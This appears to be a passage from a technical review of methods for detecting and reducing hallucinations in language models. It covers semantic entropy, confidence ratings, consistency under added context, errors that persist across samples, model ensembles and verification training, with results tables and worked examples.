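With four samples, the correlation between the scores and human ratings of whole passages was 0.76, almost as high as the 0.78 with 20 samples. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article made the check external and raised the correlation to 0.86. This improvement shows that the samples lacked some of the information needed to judge the text.

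### Measuring the spread of meanings

A short answer calls for a measure of how far the samples disagree overall. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
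4. Compute the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group.

If the probabilities are unavailable, the share of the ten answers in each group can replace them. This discrete version worked about as well.

The grouping prevents differences in phrasing from looking like uncertainty. "1894", "It opened in 1894" and "The lighthouse opened in 1894" all have the same meaning. Their entropy is zero when they are grouped, but would be ln 3, or about 1.10, if they were counted as separate answers.

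Now suppose that six of ten answers give 1894, three give 1887 and one gives 1901. The discrete version gives

*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The entropy is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give 0 whether the date is 1887 or 1894, so entropy can't detect a false date repeated ten times. Entropy also doesn't depend on which group is right. If 1887 had six answers and 1894 had three, it would still be 0.90.

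Grouping the answers takes additional computation. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. Ten answers need 18 such checks if they all have the same meaning and up to 90 if their meanings all differ.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Entropy calculated over grouped answers had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' hidden states. The classifier did even worse when it was trained on one set of questions and tested on another. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

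The test counted every wrong answer, including the repeated ones that Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address. The AUROC of 0.79 therefore understates how well the method finds arbitrary errors. This score also fits the finding of Ganesh and colleagues that detectors track consistency more reliably than correctness.

### Disagreement without a hallucination

Correct answers can also disagree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a hallucination.

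Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, give the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Robert Borden held the office until July, when Arthur Meighen succeeded him, so sampled answers can split between two correct names.

Nan and colleagues gave the conflicting answers to a second model, which classified the cause as an unclear question, missing knowledge or both. They then clarified the questions and sampled new answers. Disagreement fell sharply when the second model had labelled the question unclear, but changed little when it had attributed the conflict to missing knowledge. A system could therefore ask the user what they mean when a question is unclear and look up the fact when knowledge is missing.

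### Asking for a confidence estimate

Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, so an alternative is to have the model estimate its own reliability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced a method called P(True). The model sees several of its sampled answers, followed by one proposed answer, and chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the score. A simpler method, which works without access to probabilities, has the model write a number from 0 to 100 next to its answer.

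In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy's, even though its prompt included up to 20 examples with known answers. But P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for stronger models.

Written confidence also did worse than agreement among samples in the experiments by Nan and colleagues. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and questions | Agreement among samples | Written confidence |
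|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.663 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.745 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.891 | 0.636 |

For both models, sampling had a smaller advantage on facts recalled from memory than on school mathematics, where mistakes tend to produce many different wrong numbers.

Not every study ranks the signals in this order. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and found an AUROC of 0.688 for self-evaluation and 0.638 for agreement. Semantic entropy scored right answers as more doubtful than wrong ones. The study used only 600 responses, with five samples for each, so it is weak evidence about the methods in general, but it is a good reason to test a detector on the model it will monitor.

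Newer models can give more informative ratings. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.66 to 0.87 for most of the confidence ratings from models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS.

A third option needs only one extra call to the model. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3 answer again after an opening such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". The model repeated 83% to 90% of its right answers but 33% to 48% of its wrong ones. Confident openings worked about as well as hedged ones, so the change of context seems to matter more than the expressed doubt.

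On HotpotQA, 34.5% of GPT-3's first answers were right. At the reported rates, an answer that the model repeated after "It must be" would be right about 57% of the time. That is a useful improvement for one call, but a test on such an old model is weak evidence of how the trick would work today.

### Adding a sentence that should not matter

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) developed cross-contextual consistency, a more general test that also changes the context. They put a short sentence before the question that is on the same topic but neither supports nor contradicts any answer. For example, a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 followed a remark that artists can release EPs at any stage of their careers.

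GPT-4.1 wrote a varied set of such sentences for each question. The model under test then answered 30 times with the original prompt and 30 times with added sentences, all at temperature 1. A smaller model, Qwen3 8B, judged which answers matched.

The simplest version of the score is the share of matching pairs when one answer comes from each set. If *p*ₐ and *q*ₐ are the shares of answer *a* without and with the added sentences, it is

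*S* = Σₐ *p*ₐ*q*ₐ.

Suppose a model answers 1887 in 90% of the original samples and 1894 in the other 10%. The chance that two independent samples match is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. With the added sentences, the model answers 1887 40% of the time, 1894 50% of the time and 1901 the rest. The score, which is now the chance that an original sample matches one drawn with the added sentences, falls to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.41. The answer looked dependable under resampling but is unstable when the context changes.

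Wu and colleagues compared four signals on 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Llama 3 models. They used SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult short factual questions, along with five other benchmarks. As well as AUROC, they measured expected calibration error, which sorts the questions into bins by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy:

ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |accuracyᵢ − scoreᵢ|.

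Here *n*ᵢ is the number of questions in bin *i*, and *N* is the total. Zero is perfect. The results are averages over the 16 models:

| Signal | SimpleQA, AUROC | SimpleQA, calibration error | Biographies, AUROC | School arithmetic, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added neutral sentences | 0.823 | 0.166 | 0.873 | 0.917 |
| Resampling | 0.792 | 0.393 | 0.858 | 0.861 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.773 | 0.411 | 0.828 | 0.841 |
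| Written confidence | 0.490 | 0.778 | 0.496 | 0.532 |

On SimpleQA, written confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, and it differed from actual accuracy by 78 points on average. The added sentences improved calibration more than ranking. This may be because they make unfounded answers vary more, which lowers scores that would otherwise be far too high. Random web text of similar length still gave an AUROC of 0.801, so the sentences did not have to be well chosen.

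The gain in ranking was uneven across models. On SimpleQA, plain resampling had a higher AUROC than the new method for four of the five GPT-4.1 and Gemini models, including the full GPT-4.1 (0.762 against 0.742). Gains on the Gemma, Llama and Mistral models raised the average. The new method also needs 60 answers per question, while a resampling score could use only the first 30. Wu and colleagues counted a question as right if at least half of its sampled answers were right, so the AUROC measures how well a method ranks questions rather than individual answers.

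There is also a problem with the main formula, which subtracts a measure of the difference between the two sets from 1:

*C* = 1 − ½(*A*₀₀ + *A*₁₁ − 2*A*₀₁).

*A*₀₀ and *A*₁₁ are the shares of matching pairs within each set, and *A*₀₁ is the share between them. If a model makes 60 different guesses, all three are zero and *C* is 1, the best possible score. But the models were usually wrong on SimpleQA, so a low calibration error there requires mostly low scores. The published formula therefore seems unlikely to have produced the published results. The simpler score *S* is safer to use because it correctly gives widely scattered guesses a low value. It also did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.813 and a calibration error of 0.155.

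### Why paraphrasing did no better than resampling

Wu and colleagues attribute the weak result for paraphrasing to changes in meaning. The language model that writes the paraphrases may alter the question, in which case the correct answer should change too. The detector then counts the different answer as a sign of doubt, even if it is correct for the altered question. Adding a neutral sentence before the question leaves the question unchanged.

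But the figures are doubtful, because separate measurements would hardly ever differ by such uniform amounts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, moving from resampling to paraphrasing raises the calibration error by 0.017 and lowers the AUROC and two further measures by exactly the same amount. On the arithmetic problems, the AUROC is 0.020 lower and the calibration error 0.015 higher for all 16 models.

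The biography results don't have this pattern, and paraphrasing did worse there too, so the conclusion may still hold for long answers. It needs to be retested on short factual questions, especially because Kissling and colleagues found much better calibration with five wordings of each fact than with one.

### Long answers

Comparing whole biographies would make differences in topic look like disagreement, because one sample may describe a person's family and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then generated three new answers to each question, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They averaged the results over a claim's questions to get its score.

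On 150 claims about 21 little-documented people, this method had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly better once the system had withheld the most doubtful 20% of claims.

Asking separate questions can also expose an error that comparing whole samples would miss. *IUQ* (2026) describes a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a biography to match. Several samples may contain much the same false story, which makes it look reliable. When asked only for the profession, the model gives inconsistent answers. The factored form of Chain-of-Verification relies on the same effect.

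This argument suggests that question-based scores should be the best, but the broadest comparison does not bear that out. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested many ways of scoring long answers on several models and datasets, including 400 new questions on science and geography. One of the simplest did as well as or better than the more complex methods for scoring claims. It takes each claim *s* and averages the probability that each of *m* sampled responses entails it:

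score(*s*) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ P(response *j* entails *s*).

This method is close to SelfCheckGPT but checks claims instead of sentences. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which can mix a true claim with a false one. Invented biographies that stay consistent across answers may be too rare to affect the averages much. A method that generates its own questions can also generate bad ones.

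Bouchard and colleagues also used the scores to remove doubtful claims from the response, which made the remaining text considerably more factual. Any such filter shortens the response and may remove some true claims.

### Turning a score into a refusal

A system can use any of these scores to abstain by setting a threshold and withholding every answer that looks more doubtful. Consider an invented test of 100 questions, with the answers sorted by semantic entropy:

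| Semantic entropy | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 6 |
| Above 0, up to 0.5 | 15 | 4 |
| Above 0.5, up to 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Above 1 | 5 | 12 |

The AUROC here is 0.76. Three thresholds give these results:

| Rule | Errors avoided | Right answers withheld | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Withhold above 1 | 12 | 5 | 78% |
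| Withhold above 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 85% |
| Withhold above 0 | 24 | 30 | 87% |

The first threshold is a good tradeoff, but the last step withholds 15 more right answers to avoid four more errors. That makes sense only if one error does more harm than 3.75 right answers do good. Six errors have zero entropy, so no threshold removes them. Choosing a threshold also requires some questions with known answers, because an entropy of 0.5 doesn't always mean the same chance of being right.

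In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) calculated the share of right answers that must be discarded to reduce errors in a simulated model that is wrong 25% of the time. With well-calibrated scores and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of the right answers. The loss is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95. They put published AUROCs on realistic factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85.

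The 5% appears to be a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If so, the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 would answer 41 questions out of 100, getting 36 right and five wrong, so about 12% of its answers would be false.

Yona and colleagues suggest expressing doubt instead of withholding the answer. In the invented test, a threshold of 0.5 withholds 15 right answers, and a hedge would let the user see all of them. The user would also see the 20 wrong answers above the threshold, but with a warning. The hedge has to depend on the answer, since a model that adds "I may be wrong" to everything doesn't help the user decide what to check. The six errors with zero entropy would still appear without a hedge.

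## Which false answers survive rewording, voting and self-checking?

False answers survive when the model rarely or never produces the right answer, however the question is worded. Without outside help, rewording, voting and self-checking all draw on answers that the same model can generate, so the right answer has to appear before any of them can select it.

### How many wrong answers can a rewording correct?

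Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, without giving them any documents. For each question that a model got wrong, they examined its answers to up to 30 paraphrases. They tried each paraphrase with every combination of three instructions, all asking for only a short answer, and five decoding settings, from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.7. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them for hints and changes in meaning.

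Each error then fell into one of three groups:

- recoverable, if the model gave the right answer at least once
- expressed doubt, if the model was never right but at least once wrote that it did not know
- unrecovered, if the model was never right and never expressed doubt.

These are the shares of wrong answers in each group with ten paraphrases:

| Instructions | Recoverable | Unrecovered | Expressed doubt |
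|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Using 30 paraphrases instead of ten changed few of the labels (a kappa of about 0.8). An unrecovered error is not always strictly persistent, because the model may give a different wrong answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday.

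Adding the instruction that allows "I don't know" moved nearly all the unrecovered errors into the group with expressed doubt and almost none into the recoverable group. But a model counts as expressing doubt if it says "I don't know" once, even if it states the same false date in every other response. The fall from 36% to 4% therefore shows that someone could draw the doubt out, but not that a user would normally see it. The counts also leave out questions that the model got right at first, and the new instruction may turn some of those correct answers into needless refusals.

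### One right answer may be luck

The "recoverable" label is generous too. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 150 responses per question. If a model guessed birthdays at random, at least one of 150 independent guesses would be right with a probability of

1 − (364/365)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.34.

Real responses are far from independent, so the true chance is probably lower for birthdays, but it could be higher for a question with only a dozen plausible answers. Kim and colleagues found that, on the whole, their paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable than the original question did. This is good evidence that the paraphrases didn't hint at the answer, but it doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

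The labels can also err in the other direction, because an untried wording might recover an error that ten others did not. Trying more wordings can only shrink the unrecovered group, so for these models and questions, 36% is an upper limit on the errors that no rewording would correct or turn into doubt. The 62% figure probably overstates how often the model knew the answer.

Voting can fail to correct even a recoverable error. With 30 paraphrases, Gemma answered the median recoverable question correctly on 17% of them and Llama on 13%, or about five and four paraphrases. With five right votes, the right answer wins outright only if the 25 wrong votes are split among at least seven different answers, with none getting more than four. With four right votes, the wrong votes must be split among at least nine answers, with none getting more than three.

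Suppose a model correctly dates the Tarn Head lighthouse to 1894 under five wordings of a question, but to 1887 under 15 and to various other years under the remaining ten. A vote would select 1887. The disagreement would still justify a warning, so these errors are much easier to flag than to correct.

### What 14 methods repaired

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the original questions. Seven of them measure uncertainty, for example by comparing an answer with fresh samples, as SelfCheckGPT does. Of the errors they flagged, these seven corrected 29.5% of the recoverable ones and 3.9% of the unrecovered ones. They failed to flag about a third of the errors in each group, so they corrected a smaller share of all errors.

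Part of this gap follows from the definitions. If the right answer never appeared in 150 responses, a method that selects from new samples is unlikely to find it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question and that the gap also holds for methods that do no paraphrasing. But the labels are based on resampling as well as rewording, so this answers only part of the objection.

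The result for outside knowledge is more informative because the definitions don't limit it. Three methods supplied outside knowledge, one of them as evidence distilled from a larger model. They corrected about 20% of the unrecovered errors, far more than the other methods did, but they corrected a larger share of the recoverable errors. Presumably the added information often didn't include the necessary fact.

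The uncertainty-based detectors also gave their highest average scores to the questions with expressed doubt (0.61, compared with 0.54 for unrecovered errors and 0.43 for recoverable ones). A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark by flagging questions on which the model will express doubt if allowed to. Once the instructions allowed "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining unrecovered errors, but there were few of these, and the miss rate varied greatly between methods.

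Researchers could find out which remedy an error needs by trying some rewordings first, but they rarely do. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge to fix their errors, and most of those had not tested whether a different wording would be enough.

### The same wrong answer in every sample

Some errors do not vary across samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected such errors from four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA) questions. For every wrong answer under greedy decoding, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same. They used only one wording per question, so a paraphrase might still change some of these answers.

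They then built two kinds of test set, one in which every wrong answer was of this repeated kind and one in which every wrong answer varied. These are the AUROCs across the four models and two sets of questions:

| Signal | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True), the model's verdict on its own answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
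| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same, combined with a second model's hidden states | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy was below chance on repeated errors in six of the eight cases. This is almost inevitable given how the errors were selected, because a repeated error has zero entropy by definition and no right answer can have less. If 80% of the right answers were also unanimous, entropy computed from the same samples would give an AUROC of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The drop in the other signals is more informative because they were not used to select the errors. Self-verification by P(True) remained slightly useful.

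Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Resampling would then catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes as the model improves. Reasoning may also lower that share. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3 32B gave 542 distinct answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500 with reasoning off and 334 with it on, although part of that drop comes from more answers being right.

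### Confident errors after post-training

Tan and colleagues leave the cause of repeated errors open. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training is a main cause of confident errors. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Each base model made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and its post-trained version made 10 to 35 times as many, between 560 and 2,061.

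Those ratios exaggerate the change, because post-trained models also pass the 0.95 mark more often when they are right. A fairer comparison is the share of answers above the mark that were wrong, which by the published counts was 3% to 4% for the base models and 11% to 26% for the post-trained ones. That is still a serious loss of calibration, and it agrees with OpenAI's older measurements of GPT-4.

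The chat format explains more of the rise in confident errors after post-training than Huang, Li and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of the rise to changes in the models' weights, because post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as base models when both received the same bare prompts. But removing the chat format cut Llama 3 8B's errors from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for its base model, so the format explains about 85% of that model's increase. It explains about two thirds of the increase for Qwen3 8B and half for Mistral 7B.

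When the researchers drew ten more answers to each question that a model had confidently answered wrong, the post-trained models repeated the identical false answer in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. The 0.51 can't hold for chat models in general, since Wu and colleagues reached 0.79 on SimpleQA by resampling 16 models, including GPT-4.1. It probably reflects the choice of questions.

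The usual remedies barely touched these errors. On a subset of 4,422 questions, Llama 3 8B made 324 confident errors:

| Remedy | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to express uncertainty | 18 | 65% |
| Request to reconsider | 16 | 81% |
| Vote over ten samples | 22 | 97% |
| Withholding answers with high entropy | 16 | 97% |
| Decoding that contrasts the model's layers | 27 | 97% |

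The instruction to express uncertainty looks much worse here than the permission to answer "I don't know" did in the counts by Kim and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Their counts show whether doubt ever appeared among many responses, while the result here shows what happened to the answer a user would get, including the loss of a third of the right answers.

Huang, Li and colleagues trace the growing confidence partly to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. The loss for each pair is −ln *σ*(*β*Δ), where *σ* is the logistic function, *β* is a constant and Δ is how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always pushes Δ higher, even on facts the model never learned. Capping Δ, with a lower cap where the starting model was uncertain,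 gave 35% fewer confident errors than the standard method after eight passes through the data, but only 2.4% fewer after one. The benefit therefore depends on unusually long training.

### Supplying evidence

Retrieved text is the most direct remedy for an unrecovered error because it can contain a fact that the model never produces, but the model still has to use it. *FIDES* (2026) uses the term *stubborn hallucination* for the common failure in which a model ignores a document that contradicts what it learned in training. In experiments reviewed in *EvidentialRAG* (2026), models often accept convincing outside evidence, but when that evidence partly agrees with what they learned, they can lean towards the part that agrees.

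The method in *FIDES* counters this during decoding by giving the document more influence over tokens where it seems likely to conflict with the model's memory. With Llama 3 70B, the answers were faithful to the supplied text 92% to 94% of the time. The same rule would make the model follow a false document just as faithfully, so the method depends on the search to find accurate documents.

That trust is often misplaced. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems in which a model directs its own searches, cites a study of legal research tools that hallucinated at rates of up to 33% despite using retrieval. A retrieved passage may be on the right topic but lack the needed fact, two documents may disagree, or the model may overlook a passage in the middle of a long prompt. Ganesh and colleagues found that a paraphrase can also change which document the search returns. In a system that searches repeatedly,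 a false statement from one round can shape the next query, and the new results can make the statement look better supported.

### Reading signals inside the network

A model's hidden states can reveal some errors that its answers do not. Researchers usually detect these errors with a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states behind answers already marked right or wrong. Tan and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, and the AUROC on repeated errors was still about 0.7 to 0.8. Kim and colleagues likewise found that, among uncertainty-based methods, those using hidden states did best on unrecovered errors.

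On the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, with an average entropy of 0.115 against 0.060, but the signal from five samples per question was far too weak to tell them apart.

However, probes may detect recall rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject. Probes are good at detecting inventions with no link to the question, but bad at detecting false answers that come from the same recall process as true ones. Naming Rosa Parks instead of Claudette Colvin is presumably one of these recall errors, which are more common on popular topics, where users may be least inclined to check.

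An error can also survive repeated sampling even when the model has the relevant knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports questions on which a model never generated the right answer in 1,000 samples, although a score computed from its internal states ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. For such a question, the score could pick out the right answer from a list of candidates that included it.

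Huang, Li and colleagues found little hidden knowledge behind confident errors in Mistral 7B. They converted the model's hidden states, layer by layer, into probabilities for the next token. On confident errors, the right answer's token ranked first only about 4% of the time and below fiftieth in more than a third of cases. Probes of the middle layers did not recover the right answer either. The cases of hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*, though real, may therefore be a small part of the problem.

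Probes also have practical limits. They require answers that someone has already checked and access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to outside users. A probe can flag the wrong date, 1887, as doubtful, but it can't supply the correct one, 1894.

### Asking a different model

A second model can expose an error that it doesn't share. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two scores. Even a 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.845 for Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the science questions, and the 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879.

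Users without access to hidden states can pool the models' answers instead. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, tried this with 15 open models on 11 tasks, including school mathematics, very hard science questions, TruthfulQA and eight subjects from a broad knowledge test. They collected about 40 answers per question, either split equally among a team of models or all from one member of the team. They took the most common answer as the final one and used the entropy of the pooled answers as the warning signal.

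The researchers used separate tasks to find strong, evenly matched models, which could form 586 teams. These are the average relative changes from using a team:

| Compared with | Accuracy | AUROC of the warning signal |
|---|---|---|
| The best member alone | +1.3% | +1.8% |
| The median member alone | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| The worst member alone | +9.7% | +18.8% |

On accuracy, 92% of the teams beat their best member. The teams drew on the same 15 models and questions, so this is much weaker evidence than 586 separate trials would be. The gain is also small, about one point when the best member scores 80%. Pooling is more valuable to someone who doesn't know which model is best for the task, since it avoids the risk of picking the worst.

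Strong models benefited more reliably than weak ones. Till and colleagues suggest that a strong model's errors are more consistent, which leaves more errors for the other models to expose. Weak models hurt performance by disagreeing with right answers. A team can also outvote the only model that gets an obscure fact right, if several others learned the same falsehood.

### Errors that models share

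Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

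The panel of nine models scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. If the models had made errors independently, at the same rates on items of similar difficulty, a vote would have scored about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected from independent errors. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

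Errors were correlated even between models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest error correlation of any pair, at 0.60, above both the two OpenAI models and the two Meta models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the panel's errors more alike, and weighting the votes by each model's accuracy barely helped.

These tasks called for judgement rather than recall, and people often disagreed about the right label, so some shared errors may be defensible minority readings. But even on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. The 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found looks more hopeful partly because they counted only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and one model was five times the size of the other.

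Results were similar for medical questions, which do require remembered facts. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) pooled the answers of 12 models from six providers to 3,076 multiple-choice questions. The vote was right on 88.0% of the questions and cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model, which was right on 88.3%. The best committee, chosen after seeing the results, had four models, was right on 89.4%, and cost 3.1 times as much as the best single model.

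All 12 models missed 3.5% of the questions, so no way of choosing among their answers could have got those right. On another 8.5%, at least one model chose the right option but the vote still failed. Some of these right answers were probably lucky, as with a single success in 150 responses, but the larger loss came from failing to pick out an available right answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest routing, where a system picks the model best suited to each question or asks another model for a second opinion only if the first seems unsure, though the second method would miss confident errors.

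Choosing models that differ in the right way may reduce the overlap. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their responses to 100 open-ended prompts. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

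(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Texts that share patterns compress well together, so the compression distance between them is small. The researchers then removed the part of this distance that response length and character frequency could explain. Pairs of models whose responses were still far apart tended to share somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The correlation between distance and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22 after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

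Teams of five models chosen for this kind of difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other teams of equal ability. A team answered only when at least three members agreed. The number of right answers rose only slightly, so most of the avoided errors probably became abstentions.

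## Can training make models check themselves and answer consistently?

Training can make a model's checks more reliable and its answers less dependent on wording, but the best results so far come from training data that include the right answers. Rewarding agreement alone can reinforce the answer a model already tends to give, even if that answer is false.

Training a model to check itself could save computation, because the model could do the checking in a single response, while prompted checks and repeated sampling can take dozens of calls per question. Another reason to train is that prompted checks are unreliable, since asking a model to reconsider can introduce more errors than it corrects.

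### Learning to check an answer and abstain

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, fine-tuned models to write out a check before answering. Their method, VeriFY, builds each training example in five steps:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a verification question about the same fact.
3. The first model answers the verification question without seeing its earlier answer.
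4. It answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and answer in view.
5. A judge model compares the two answers to the original question. If they agree, the example ends with the answer. If they conflict, it ends with a statement that the model doesn't know.

Suppose a model first answers that Toronto is the capital of Canada. One kind of verification question rewords the original and asks which city is the seat of Canada's national government. Another works backwards and asks which country has Toronto as its capital. Altinisik and colleagues tried nine kinds and used the best four, but for Gemma 2 9B, rewording alone gave almost the same overall score as the four together.

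In one example, a model is asked who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared, in 1950. It first answers Eisenhower, then switches to Truman when the question is reworded. Truman is correct, but the example still ends with the model declining to answer. The method therefore teaches a model to withhold doubtful answers rather than correct them.

Training on such examples could also teach the model that Eisenhower was president in 1950. To prevent this, the training loss skips every stage that contains a false answer:

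loss = −Σⱼ (1 − *H*ⱼ) Σₜ log P(*t* | all earlier text).

*H*ⱼ is 1 if stage *j* contains a false answer and 0 otherwise, and the inner sum runs over the tokens *t* of that stage. The false answer stays in the context, so the model learns how to respond to it without learning to produce it. A stricter version skips everything up to the last false answer.

The researchers kept only examples in which the model, when checking its first answer, accepted a right one or rejected a wrong one. This filter removes persistent errors, because a model that repeats its mistake during the check accepts its wrong answer. Training on those examples would have taught the model to approve false answers, but leaving them out gives it no practice at catching the errors that are hardest to detect.

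The table compares VeriFY, in its stricter version, with two other ways of abstaining. Knowledge probing trains a model to say that it doesn't know wherever its first answer was wrong. The sampling method gives an answer only if at least half of the fresh samples support it. The figures are percentages of all TriviaQA questions, and the rest are abstentions:

| Method | Gemma 2 9B, right | Gemma 2 9B, wrong | Qwen2.5 7B, right | Qwen2.5 7B, wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, right | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong |
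|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 67.1 | 32.2 | 79.9 | 14.8 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 52.9 | 7.9 | 70.2 | 9.5 |
| Sampling | 74.0 | 11.3 | 54.9 | 6.9 | 58.4 | 2.1 |
| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 61.1 | 10.5 | 75.8 | 9.7 |

For Gemma, VeriFY avoided 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 2.3 right ones. Sampling did slightly worse on both counts, avoiding 10.7 and losing 3. For Llama, VeriFY avoided 5.1 wrong answers and lost 4.1 right ones, while sampling avoided 12.7 and lost 21.5. Choosing sampling over VeriFY for Llama would therefore mean losing about 2.3 right answers for each additional wrong one avoided, which could be acceptable where errors are dangerous.

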